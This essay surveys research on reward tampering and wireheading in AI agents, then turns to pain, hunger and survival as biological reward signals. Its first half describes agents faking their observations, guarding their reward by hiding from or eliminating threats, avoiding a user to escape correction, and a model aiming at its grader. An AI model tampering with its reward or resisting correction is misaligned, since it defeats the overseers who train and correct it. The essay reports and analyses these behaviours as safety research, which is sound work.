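In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. Their "delusion box" sits between an agent and the world and can replace anything the agent observes. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

Each idealized agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which no real computer could do. The agents differ in what gives them utility.

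The reinforcement learning agent's reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Its expected average reward is at least P if it tries the box and at most P·r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, since the reward in a world without the box can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore try the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.8, it will try it once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists.

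The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations meet some test, and the utility halves with each step of delay. The box can fake those observations, so having a goal doesn't make the agent safe. If the real goal takes 20 steps and a convincing fake takes 3, the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence and stops receiving any information from outside.

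The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing about the environment from observations it has written itself, so it has no lasting reason to use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

The recommendation to build knowledge-seeking agents looks doubtful. Aslanides put a source of random noise next to the starting position of several such agents. Two of them, designed to seek observations they considered improbable, watched the noise and never explored. A third, which valued only observations that changed its beliefs, explored normally. Ring and Orseau's analysis doesn't encounter this problem because its environments are deterministic programs. In any case, an agent that seeks only knowledge is of little use to a designer who wants a practical task done, such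 as cleaning a kitchen.

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by storing each agent's program inside the world, where other things can overwrite it. They added an agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its program is intact and 0 otherwise, so it values only its own survival. This agent has little use for the box, because it needs accurate information about threats. But it can become extremely cautious. If an action once deleted its program for one step, the agent may never try that action again, and so never find out whether it has become harmless.

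The reinforcement learning agent behaves the same way under some conditions. In Ring and Orseau's simplified case, the box reports a reward of 1 at every step while the agent's original program is intact. The only thing that can replace that program is a "simpleton" that makes the box report 0. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program has survived, so the best policy for getting reward is also the best policy for surviving. The agent changes only the reward part of its observations, so it can still see danger coming. Agents that seek goals or predictions must also falsify the rest of their observations, so they can't see danger while using the box. The goal-seeking agent might therefore look for a safe place before it uses the box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways to get one.

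Bill Hibbard's reply, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments".

### Would a capable agent tamper?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward, because its evidence about its goal is ambiguous. Suppose that whenever the kitchen is clean, a robot's owner presses a button that gives the robot a reward of 1. The robot could conclude that clean kitchens produce reward, or that button presses do. Both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the owner presses the button only for clean kitchens. If somebody presses it in a dirty kitchen, the reward still arrives, as only the second hypothesis predicts. No observation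 can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward the robot could learn from comes from a button press. A robot that wants as much reward as possible therefore has a reason to try pressing the button itself.

A wireheaded agent can still be dangerous if it could lose its reward. Aslanides's agent was harmless after it reached its square because nothing in that maze could take the reward away again. Tyler points out that heroin addicts still need money for the next dose, and that some of them turn to crime to get it. Similarly, a machine with a jammed sensor needs electricity, and it needs people not to repair the sensor. If it already gets the maximum reward at every step, it can get more only by making the reward last longer, which is why Ring and Orseau's agent behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. According to an essay on The Decoder about the 2022 paper, deploying a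 sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This is a much stronger claim than saying the agent would tamper with its reward, since it also requires the agent to be able to overcome human resistance.

Other writers think a capable agent could leave its reward alone, because it would judge the change by its current goals. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares a chess program that maximizes its reward signal with one that values winning positions on the board. The first program gains by fixing its sensor so that it always reports a win, but the second would gain nothing from this because the board would be the same. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, which Everitt and Hutter use as an analogy, only the first program would enter a machine that offers wonderful illusions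 but makes its user useless to the real world.

Tyler sets out two conditions for an agent to resist wireheading. It must judge any change to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent the state it is supposed to produce. A robot whose goal is a clean kitchen can predict that the kitchen would stay dirty if it changed its goal to accept a dirty one, so it will reject the change. But the planet-cooling machine can cheat without changing its goals, because its goal is already to get low readings. Tyler thinks most of the difficulty is in meeting the second condition, since the designer has to give the machine a sophisticated understanding of what temperature is and how thermometers measure it.

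Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions whether training by reward produces an agent that wants reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as those that made a robot wipe a worktop, and this can happen without the robot having any concept of reward. The robot might end up caring about worktops instead. If it later learned about the button that gives it reward, it could foresee that pressing it would train it to press buttons and neglect worktops. It would then have a reason not to press the button, and if it never did, reward would never strengthen the habit.

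Steven Byrnes takes a similar view of agents that learn a model of the world. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that wireheading is possible for them but not inevitable. Such an agent judges a plan by how much it has learned to value the things the plan involves, so whether it wants to wirehead depends on what it credited for past rewards. It will want clean worktops if it credited the clean worktop, but will want the reward signal itself if it credited the signal. Similarly, people often know that a drug would feel very good and still don't want to take it, but may crave it after the first dose.

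The two sides disagree about how the trained agent ranks its plans. Cohen and colleagues assume that it ranks them by predicted reward, including the reward it would receive after tampering. Turner and Byrnes think that it may rank them by values that past reward has shaped, and that an agent with those values may see no value in a future full of reward gained by tampering.

Aslanides's agent ranks plans by predicted reward because it is programmed to, so the argument that an agent has reason to tamper with its reward signal applies fully to it. Designers don't program such a criterion into a large language model, so we have to find out what training has produced. Africa and Ting's experiment doesn't help much here, since their models may have learned to write high grades simply because reward followed high grades, as Turner would expect. Højmark and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's o3 are more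 informative, because the model's behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader, and did so far more closely late in training. This suggests that reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims at whatever produces its reward, at least in coding tasks, although trying to satisfy a grader is still some way from trying to take control of it.

Turner's argument also depends on the order in which an agent learns things. An agent that already values clean worktops may refuse to try the button, but one that happens to press it early in training, before it values anything much, will be strongly reinforced for doing so. Africa and Ting's models were in a similar position, since they could write a high grade from the first round.

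### Removing the incentive

Designers can lock away or encrypt the reward process to guard against tampering, but Everitt and colleagues (2021) don't expect this to keep working, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Tyler agrees, and also rejects making an agent feel revulsion at the thought of changing its goals, because it might hire somebody else to make the change. Researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the agent has nothing to gain by tampering.

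In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed having the agent evaluate every imagined future with its current reward function. A future in which it has rewritten the function to return 1 for everything then scores no higher for the change. But this can make the agent resist correction. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks. If it foresees that meeting the user would lead it to stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that a different version, which plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions, has no reason to avoid the user. It walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

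This works only under certain assumptions. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, so people must not be able to read it. If they could, the agent might change its function to convince them that it would cooperate. Evaluating futures with the current function also doesn't prevent false inputs. The planet-cooling machine can keep its reward function intact and still use the liquid nitrogen to falsify its input.

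To deal with false inputs, Hibbard proposes computing reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. If a robot tapes a picture of a clean kitchen over its camera, its model still records that it did so and that the kitchen is dirty. This works only if the model is accurate and the reward function reads it correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it might shoot itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Such an agent would have those problems, but a model can also be good enough for most purposes and still be wrong about the one thing that the reward depends on. In a large neural network, it may also be very hard to find where the model represents the kitchen.

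Decoupled feedback addresses the problem of the robot in the shower. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a situation is only from the reward it receives there, so the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited. With decoupled feedback, the robot can learn about the shower while it is somewhere else, perhaps by asking a supervisor in the laboratory whether standing in the shower is useful. If the designer knows that at most one place corrupts the feedback, the robot can ask about the shower in three different places and accept the majority answer, since at least two of the answers will be right. Everitt and colleagues (2017) find that such richer data can sometimes deal completely with systematic sensor errors.

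Using several sources of information fails when the same corruption affects all of them. If the robot has deceived the supervisor, asking the question in three rooms will produce the same wrong answer each time. The agent may also go too far to get information. The 2021 paper gives the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user about the user's preferences. In language models, cutting the link between self-grades and reward may not be enough. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it.

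The 2017 paper also considers quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from all situations whose observed reward meets a threshold, rather than always picking the one with the highest. If 100 situations meet the threshold and only one is corrupt, the agent has a 1% chance of ending up there. An agent that maximizes observed reward would always choose the corrupt situation if it had the highest observed reward. The protection disappears if good situations are rare or corrupt ones are common.

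In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent still gets a reward signal but treats it as evidence about what the designer values. Their chess agent considers several possible utility functions, each assigning a value to every outcome, and uses its rewards to infer which one is right.

This is not enough by itself, because the agent can arrange the evidence so that its goal becomes easy to achieve. Suppose it assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another on which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, it will observe a reward that only the second function can explain. It will then be certain that losing is good, so it expects this plan to be worth 1.

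Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions that pass a consistency test. The agent makes two predictions of the reward that will follow an action. One is its ordinary prediction of what it will observe, and the other comes from its beliefs about the utility function. If it loses and fixes the sensor, it is certain to observe a 1, but its beliefs about the utility function give a 1 only a 1/3 chance. The predictions disagree, so the action is forbidden. For any action a that passes, Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's estimate of its value reduces to

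V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(u) u(s),

where the sum runs over all outcomes s and all utility functions u. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by manipulating it. Losing is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent stays in the game. The designer never has to list the actions that count as wireheading.

In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent chose only from actions that passed the test, and under most settings all of those actions left the sensor working properly.

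The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. The test also requires the agent's two sets of beliefs to agree whenever its sensor is working. The simulated agent could meet this requirement by using two states known to be free of tampering, but nobody had a general method for giving a realistic agent such beliefs. The design removes only the agent's motive to tamper. A sensor stuck at 0 still passes the test in the neutral position, where the reward would have been 0 anyway, and another person could still tamper with the sensor.

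Even if designers completely solved tampering, they would still have to choose the reward. The boat that circled for power-ups never tampered with its score counter, so it would pass every test described here.

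## Pain and hunger as reward signals

Pain and hunger are two of the signals in an animal's inherited reward circuitry. Biologists can trace both from sensor to behaviour, but they still disagree about which change in a hungry animal's brain is rewarding.

### From injury to avoidance

Pain usually begins in nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue. Many nociceptors in the skin contain a protein channel that opens at about 43°C, roughly the temperature at which heat starts to hurt. Nociceptor signals travel to the spinal cord at 5 to 30 metres per second along fast fibres and at about one metre per second along slow ones. Someone who stubs a toe therefore feels a sharp pain at once and a dull ache about a second later.

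Some pain signals trigger a reflex in the spinal cord that starts to pull a hand off a hot hob before the person feels anything. Others continue to the brain, where the somatosensory cortex mainly registers where the stimulus is and how strong, while the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula have more to do with how unpleasant it is. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues asked hypnotized volunteers to put a hand in painfully hot water and used suggestion to make the pain seem more or less unpleasant. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the unpleasantness, but activity in the somatosensory cortex hardly changed.

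Drugs and brain damage can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on morphine. Patients who receive it before an injury often report no pain afterwards, but those who receive it once the pain has begun may say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. Some lobotomized patients say the same. The essay also describes a man whose stroke damaged his somatosensory cortex. When researchers applied heat to one spot on his arm, he became agitated and reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in the arm, but he couldn't say where and rejected words such as "burning".

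In reinforcement learning terms, the location and type of damage are part of the observation, and the unpleasantness is closer to the reward. The man with the stroke had the negative reward without most of the observation, while the patients on morphine had only the observation.

The reflex has already pulled the hand off the hob, so the reward mostly affects what the person does next time. Suppose touching the hob has a learned value of 0, the burn gives a reward of −10, and nothing else of value follows. With a step size of 0.1, the temporal-difference rule lowers the value to −1 after one burn and about −6.5 after ten. With a step size of 0.8, it lowers the value to −8 after one burn. Animals often learn from pain at something like the higher rate. A rat that gets a single shock on entering a dark compartment will usually hesitate much longer at the entrance the next day. But like Ring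 and Orseau's survival-seeking agent, an animal that never goes back can't find out that the danger has gone.

### People born without pain

Nociceptors rely on a sodium channel, Nav1.7, to turn a weak response into a full nerve impulse. The gene SCN9A encodes this channel. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described in *Nature* six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain and whose copies of SCN9A did not work.

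The six people studied could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure, but not pain. The older ones had learned what should hurt, and would act as if in pain after a football tackle. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting themselves in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that were noticed only because they limped or stopped using a limb. The research began with a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him.

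Six people are too few to estimate how much the condition shortens life, and researchers are more likely to notice families with dramatic injuries. Still, these six people's other senses and knowledge of what is dangerous did not make up for the missing pain signal.

People with a weakened sense of pain tend to have milder versions of the same problems. Gwern cites an Italian family, the Marsilis, who feel pain only briefly and accumulate scars and broken bones. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a different mutation, regularly burned or cut herself doing housework and delayed treatment for a badly damaged hip. Much of the harm comes from ordinary activity. Even lying in bed causes bed sores if a person never shifts position, which people with normal sensation do without having to think about it.

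### Hunger before and after the first bite

The brain tracks the body's need for food through several hormones. An empty stomach releases ghrelin. Fat cells release leptin and the pancreas releases insulin, and the levels of both fall during a fast. All three hormones act on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, ghrelin excites these neurons, while leptin and insulin inhibit them, so fasting increases their activity through all three hormones. Well-fed mice eat voraciously when researchers activate these neurons. Destroying them in adult mice causes weight loss and can lead to starvation.

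Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, used behaviour to test whether AgRP neuron activity is unpleasant. They switched on these neurons in well-fed mice in some places and with some flavours, and the mice came to avoid those places and flavours. When they silenced the neurons in hungry mice, the mice learned to prefer the places and flavours paired with silencing. This suggests that a fall in AgRP activity can teach an animal where to go and what to eat.

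But the mice would not perform a task to switch the neurons off. Thirst seems to work differently. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* finds that mice drink because drinking ends an unpleasant signal. If hunger worked the same way, we would expect mice to perform a task to end it too.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, made AgRP neurons fluoresce when active and measured the light through an optical fibre in the brain. When they gave a pellet of ordinary food to mice that had fasted overnight, the neurons' activity fell mostly within the first minute, and on average 96% of the fall came before the first bite. The mice responded this way the first time, without training. The researchers had expected the activity to decline gradually as a hungry mouse ate.

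The size of the fall depended on what the researchers offered and how hungry the mouse was:

| What the mouse received | Change in AgRP signal, fasted mice | Change in AgRP signal, fed mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food | −37% | −5% |
| Peanut butter | −54% | −24% |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not eat | −39% | not reported |

The first two rows give the change after five minutes, and the last row gives it after two. A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet had little effect, so the neurons were responding to food and not just to a new object. The fall in activity lasts only if the mouse eats, because keeping it down requires feedback from the gut.

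AgRP neurons make a mouse eat, so it is puzzling that their firing falls just as it starts eating. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* offers two explanations. The fall may end the search for food so that the animal can start eating, or it may provide quick feedback on eating while the slower satiety hormones build up.

Chen and Knight (2016) review this puzzle in *Making sense of the sensory regulation of hunger neurons*, and the same laboratory tested a solution. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour and offered food only after the stimulation stopped. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect mostly persisted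 when food came half an hour after the stimulation ended, so hunger seems to leave a lasting change elsewhere in the brain.

That change makes food more rewarding. Mice learned to prefer a flavour of calorie-free gel if the researchers had stimulated their AgRP neurons before offering it. Mice also pressed a lever to switch these neurons on, which they should not do if the signal is unpleasant. But they did this only if they had learned to use the lever with food available. Mice trained without food hardly pressed it, so the activity is apparently not rewarding in itself.

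These experiments rule out some simple answers about what the brain rewards. If the reward were just the fall in AgRP activity, a hungry mouse could get much of it by looking at peanut butter in a cage. If the reward were the arrival of nutrients in the blood, it would come many minutes after the bite. The reward is more likely to be the taste and smell of food, weighted by how hungry the animal has recently been. Recordings of dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from reward, support this. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* finds that AgRP activity increases the dopamine response to food but doesn't raise dopamine when there is no food.

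The drop in activity may still contribute to learning. Chen and colleagues accept that an unpleasant signal could operate before an animal finds food. They point out that Betley's team measured the effect of continuing activity without food, while Chen's team measured what remained after the activity stopped, so both results can be right. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2023) found that the timing of the drop helps a mouse associate a place with food. Constant stimulation, which prevents the drop, did not produce this learning.

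### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for a reward that depends on need. Each regulated quantity in the body, such as glucose or temperature, has a current level h and an ideal level h*, its set point. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

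D = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and n and m are constants that set how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

In the simplest useful case, an animal has one need, and its drive equals the squared distance from the set point. The reward for a meal is the drop in drive. If the animal has a food deficit of 4 units and eats a meal worth 3, the deficit falls to 1 and the reward is 16 − 1 = 15. If it starts with a deficit of only 1, the same meal takes it past the set point to a surplus of 2, and the reward is 1 − 4 = −3. The hungry animal therefore learns to repeat the meal, while the nearly full one learns not to.

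The formula can also make one need reduce the reward for meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need still gives the squared distance, so the hungry animal's meal still has a reward of 15. If the animal also has a water deficit of 4, its drive is √(256 + 256), or about 22.6, before the meal and √(1 + 256), or about 16.0, after it. The reward is only about 6.6 because the animal is still just as thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin count this as one way their formula matches real animals, which find food less rewarding when they have an unrelated need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt, where the dopamine response to the taste depends on whether the animal is short of sodium.

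An animal can't gain reward overall by starving itself in order to enjoy eating. Going from a deficit of 1 to a deficit of 4 gives a reward of −15, and the meal that reverses it gives +15. If the animal discounts later reward by a factor of 0.9 per step and eats one step after going hungry, the meal counts for only 13.5, so the cycle's net reward is −1.5. The vacuum robot did gain from its loop, because dumping dirt gave it no negative reward.

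The same cancellation holds for any series of actions. Write D₀ for the starting drive, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. If the drive stays within limits, the total discounted reward over an unlimited future is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change its initial drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives low, especially in the near future. Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that maximizing this reward and keeping the body stable are the same problem. This depends on discounting, because if the discount factor γ is 1, the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. An animal that nearly starves and then recovers would get as much reward as one that eats regularly.

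Drive can't be negative, so the total reward can't exceed D₀. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows that this cap alone does not prevent wireheading, because artificial agents given an action that reset their needs usually failed to learn their task.

The formula doesn't explain how an animal knows what a meal will do to its body. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates this from taste and other sensations in the mouth. An error in the estimate could make an animal overeat, which they use to explain why very tasty food can be rewarding even when the animal doesn't need it. The AgRP recordings fit a similar idea. Activity falls at the sight of food, so it looks more like a forecast of need than a measure of the current deficit. Peanut butter still lowered it in fed mice, so the forecast probably reflects how good the food is as well as how much the animal lacks.

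### How a few sensors train many behaviours

Inherited circuits can recognize sweetness or a burn, but they can't contain instructions for opening a tin. An animal can instead learn to value the steps that lead to a reward. Suppose a hungry animal walks down a path, reaches a tree, picks a fruit and eats it for a reward of 15. At first, it places no value on the path or the tree. The table shows its value estimates after each trip, with a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. It assumes that the animal is equally hungry each time and updates each value as it goes.

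| Trips completed | Value of the path | Value of the tree | Value of the fruit in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| Very many | 12.2 | 13.5 | 15 |

The first time an animal follows a path to a tree and eats its fruit, only the fruit gains value, because only eating produces a reward. On the second trip, the animal expects something good when it reaches the fruit, and this raises the value of the tree. On the third, the path gains value too. The inherited part of the system only registers the meal. It would train the animal to fish or open a fridge in the same way, and a person can learn to value a wage through a much longer chain of events. Pain also changes the value of the events that lead to it, so the click of a gas hob can become a warning.

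This can happen quickly. Chen and colleagues stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice before giving them a new kind of pellet. After one such session, the mice went on eating much more of that pellet in later sessions without stimulation. The appetite disappeared once they had spent a night with the pellets freely available in their home cage, so later experience can still correct learned value.

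An animal can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the only inherited signal is the distance from the temperature set point, and this is enough to train a response to a cue that does not itself affect temperature.

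### Why pain resists override

People can usually put off eating for a few hours if they have something better to do. Pain is harder to ignore, even for someone who knows what is causing it and has decided to carry on. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined a nervous system without this conflict between pain and intention, in which running across hot sand to reach water would feel good because it was the right thing to do.

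Gwern replies that the plan may be wrong. Suppose the runner expects the water to be worth 20 and the burns to be worth −8. The total is 12, so the runner goes. If there is no water, the total is −8, and the runner has a reason to turn back and to distrust similar plans. In Morsella's design, the plan would determine how the run feels. The runner would feel good for as long as it believed there was water, and its burned feet would give it no reason to doubt that. Pain is useful because it depends on the state of the body, whatever the runner believes.

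On this account, people must be able to act despite pain. They often do, as when they put up with a vaccination needle, and in an extreme case someone may cut off a trapped hand to survive. But they can't set the penalty for damage to zero. Damage has to make the total reward lower than it would otherwise have been, but it matters little whether pain itself is a negative number. In a task of fixed length, adding 10 to every reward adds the same total to every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

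The best evidence for the argument comes from the surgeon Paul Brand, who treated patients whose nerves no longer carried pain because of leprosy or diabetes. His team spent years developing gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of danger, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The team then added electric shocks. These worked as a punishment, but patients could control the system, so they switched it off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. This is a case of reward tampering, and it happened even though the patients knew about the danger and had every reason to want healthy hands.

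Pain is easier to change than this argument suggests, since a placebo can reduce it. In 1978, Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields gave placebos to patients who had just had wisdom teeth out. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, increased the pain of those whom the placebo had helped, which suggests that expecting relief had released the brain's own opioids. Even a false belief can therefore change the signal, which Gwern argues should be dangerous. But a patient can't decide to believe that a pill will work, and the relief is usually partial.

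During the Second World War, the anaesthetist Henry Beecher questioned about 200 seriously wounded soldiers. Roughly three-quarters had so little pain that they didn't want relief, though most had received no morphine for hours. He thought this was because the wound meant an escape from the battlefield. The same men would protest about a clumsily inserted needle, so they had not become insensitive to pain in general. Pain that stops a soldier from running could get him killed, so it makes evolutionary sense for the body to reduce pain in an emergency, though the soldiers did not choose to reduce theirs.

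Ritual comes closest to deliberate control of pain. Observers have described people who walk on hot coals or hang from hooks through their skin without obvious distress. But a calm face is weak evidence that someone feels nothing, especially when the ritual demands composure. When Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues studied a Hindu festival in Mauritius where worshippers pierce their skin, participants reported pain, and those who reported more of it gave more money afterwards. This looks more like accepting the pain of a vaccination for the sake of something else than like controlling pain.

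Other needs can also change pain. In 2018, Amber Alhadeff and colleagues found that hunger reduced mice's responses to long-lasting inflammatory pain but left their immediate responses to injury largely intact. A starving animal with a sore leg still has to look for food, but it also has to notice when something bites it. Conversely, *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* reports that stimulating part of a pain pathway made fasted mice eat less, mainly by lengthening the gaps between bouts of eating.

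Gwern's claim is therefore too broad. Expectation, danger or hunger can suppress pain through inherited circuits, but people have very little ability to switch it off on purpose. The argument explains why a voluntary switch would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that pain is as strong as it should be or that it stops when it should. Someone whose back still hurts long after an injury has healed can't end the pain by knowing that it no longer signals an injury.

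## Why survival itself is a poor signal to learn from

Pain can outlast the injury that caused it, and peanut butter can tempt a mouse that has already eaten. Rewarding survival itself seems to avoid such errors, since pain and hunger only stand in for survival. An animal could be "wired directly for survival" in two different ways. It could have a fitness-only reward, which is given only for staying alive or having offspring and not for any of the steps that lead there. Or it could have an inborn desire to survive, meaning that it understands what survival is and wants it without having learned to.

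Even a worm could have a fitness-only reward, since it requires no understanding, but an animal would learn very little from it. An inborn desire to survive is a separate proposal, because a person could have one and still feel hunger and pain. A genome would have great difficulty specifying that desire, because the brain hasn't yet learned to represent survival.

### A reward for being alive

Suppose an animal gets a reward of 1 for every day it is alive, and discounts later reward by a factor of 0.9 a day. Its value estimate for every situation settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it then spends a day eating berries, temporal-difference learning compares the outcome with that estimate, and the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The error is also 0 if the animal sleeps all day or walks along the edge of a cliff without falling off, so it learns nothing as long as it survives. On the day it dies,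 it gets no reward and can expect none later, so the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, but the animal is dead and can't learn from it. A program that plays computer games can learn from a reward like this because it can lose thousands of lives and keep its value estimates each time.

The body cannot directly reward an animal for whatever improves its chance of surviving, because no organ senses that chance. The body can measure its temperature, the sugar, salt and carbon dioxide in its blood, and damage to its tissues, and it could combine these into an estimate of how much danger it is in. A reward based on that estimate would be much like the one in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, which depends on how far the body is from its set points. A set of signals like hunger and pain is therefore the closest thing to a survival reward that a body can compute. Fitness would be even harder to measure, since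 it is an expectation about later generations and includes help for relatives.

A parent is at least alive to receive a reward for offspring, but the reward comes very late. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Steven Byrnes's theory of the brain, argues that an animal relying on rewards for survival or reproduction would die or fail to mate before it learned from them. A child of five who becomes a parent at 25 eats about 22,000 meals in between, and the birth doesn't indicate which of them helped. A value function can carry reward back along a chain of events, but this takes repetition, and an animal grows up only once. The animal that walked to the fruit tree gave the path no value until its third trip.

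Mating happens closer to the birth but still predicts it poorly. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. A person whose only reward was the birth would be rewarded for about one encounter in 50, nine months later.

### Too few offspring to learn from

Even if the reward arrived immediately, an animal would get it too rarely to learn much from it. Samuelson and Swinkels credit the economist Arthur Robson with making this argument in 2001. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, note that in a population of constant size, an organism that reproduces alone leaves one offspring on average, and a couple leaves two. An individual that tried to learn from how many offspring it had would have hardly any data.

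In one example, an animal has two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities, so A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3. The animal tries each option once and then commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the animal chooses A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. It makes the wrong choice one time in three, while an animal that inherits a preference for A never does.

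After their trials, the experimenters average (2/3)(5/3) + (1/3)(4/3) = 14/9 offspring, compared with 15/9 for animals with the inherited preference. This difference roughly doubles the ratio of inheritors to experimenters in ten generations. To cut its error rate to 5%, an experimenter would need about a dozen trials of each option, by which time it would have had about 36 offspring.

Survival is an even worse signal, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose one habit gives an animal a 90% chance of surviving each year, and another gives it 92%. The difference is important, because it raises average remaining life from 10 years to 12.5. An observer who wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about

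n = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

animals following each habit for a year. The constant 7.85 comes from the observer's two requirements. Now suppose that two diets differ by 200 kilocalories a day, and that daily intake varies with a standard deviation of 400. By the same standards, telling them apart takes

n = 7.85 × 2 × 400² / 200² ≈ 63

days on each diet. A single animal could finish that comparison in about four months and use the answer for the rest of its life.

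An animal could lean towards the better habit with less certainty than this. But that would lower the constant in both formulas by the same factor, so the survival comparison would still need about 50 times as many observations, each a year of one animal's life. Watching other animals die would help only when the difference in survival was large. If a habit cut yearly survival from 90% to 45%, about 13 animals per habit would be enough to reveal it, but few animals could keep track of the thousands of lives needed to detect a difference of two percentage points.

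Natural selection isn't short of data in this way, because a population of a few thousand animals supplies that many lives every year. To explain why animals should still learn for themselves, Robson and Robalino compare evolution to the owner of a firm, an analogy they credit to Ken Binmore. The owner sets the manager's incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about the business.

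In one foraging model, an animal divides its time among several foods and can look for each one in several places. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, natural selection could make the whole routine innate. If those chances change too quickly for that, the animal does best if it inherits a preference for the right mix of foods and learns where to find them.

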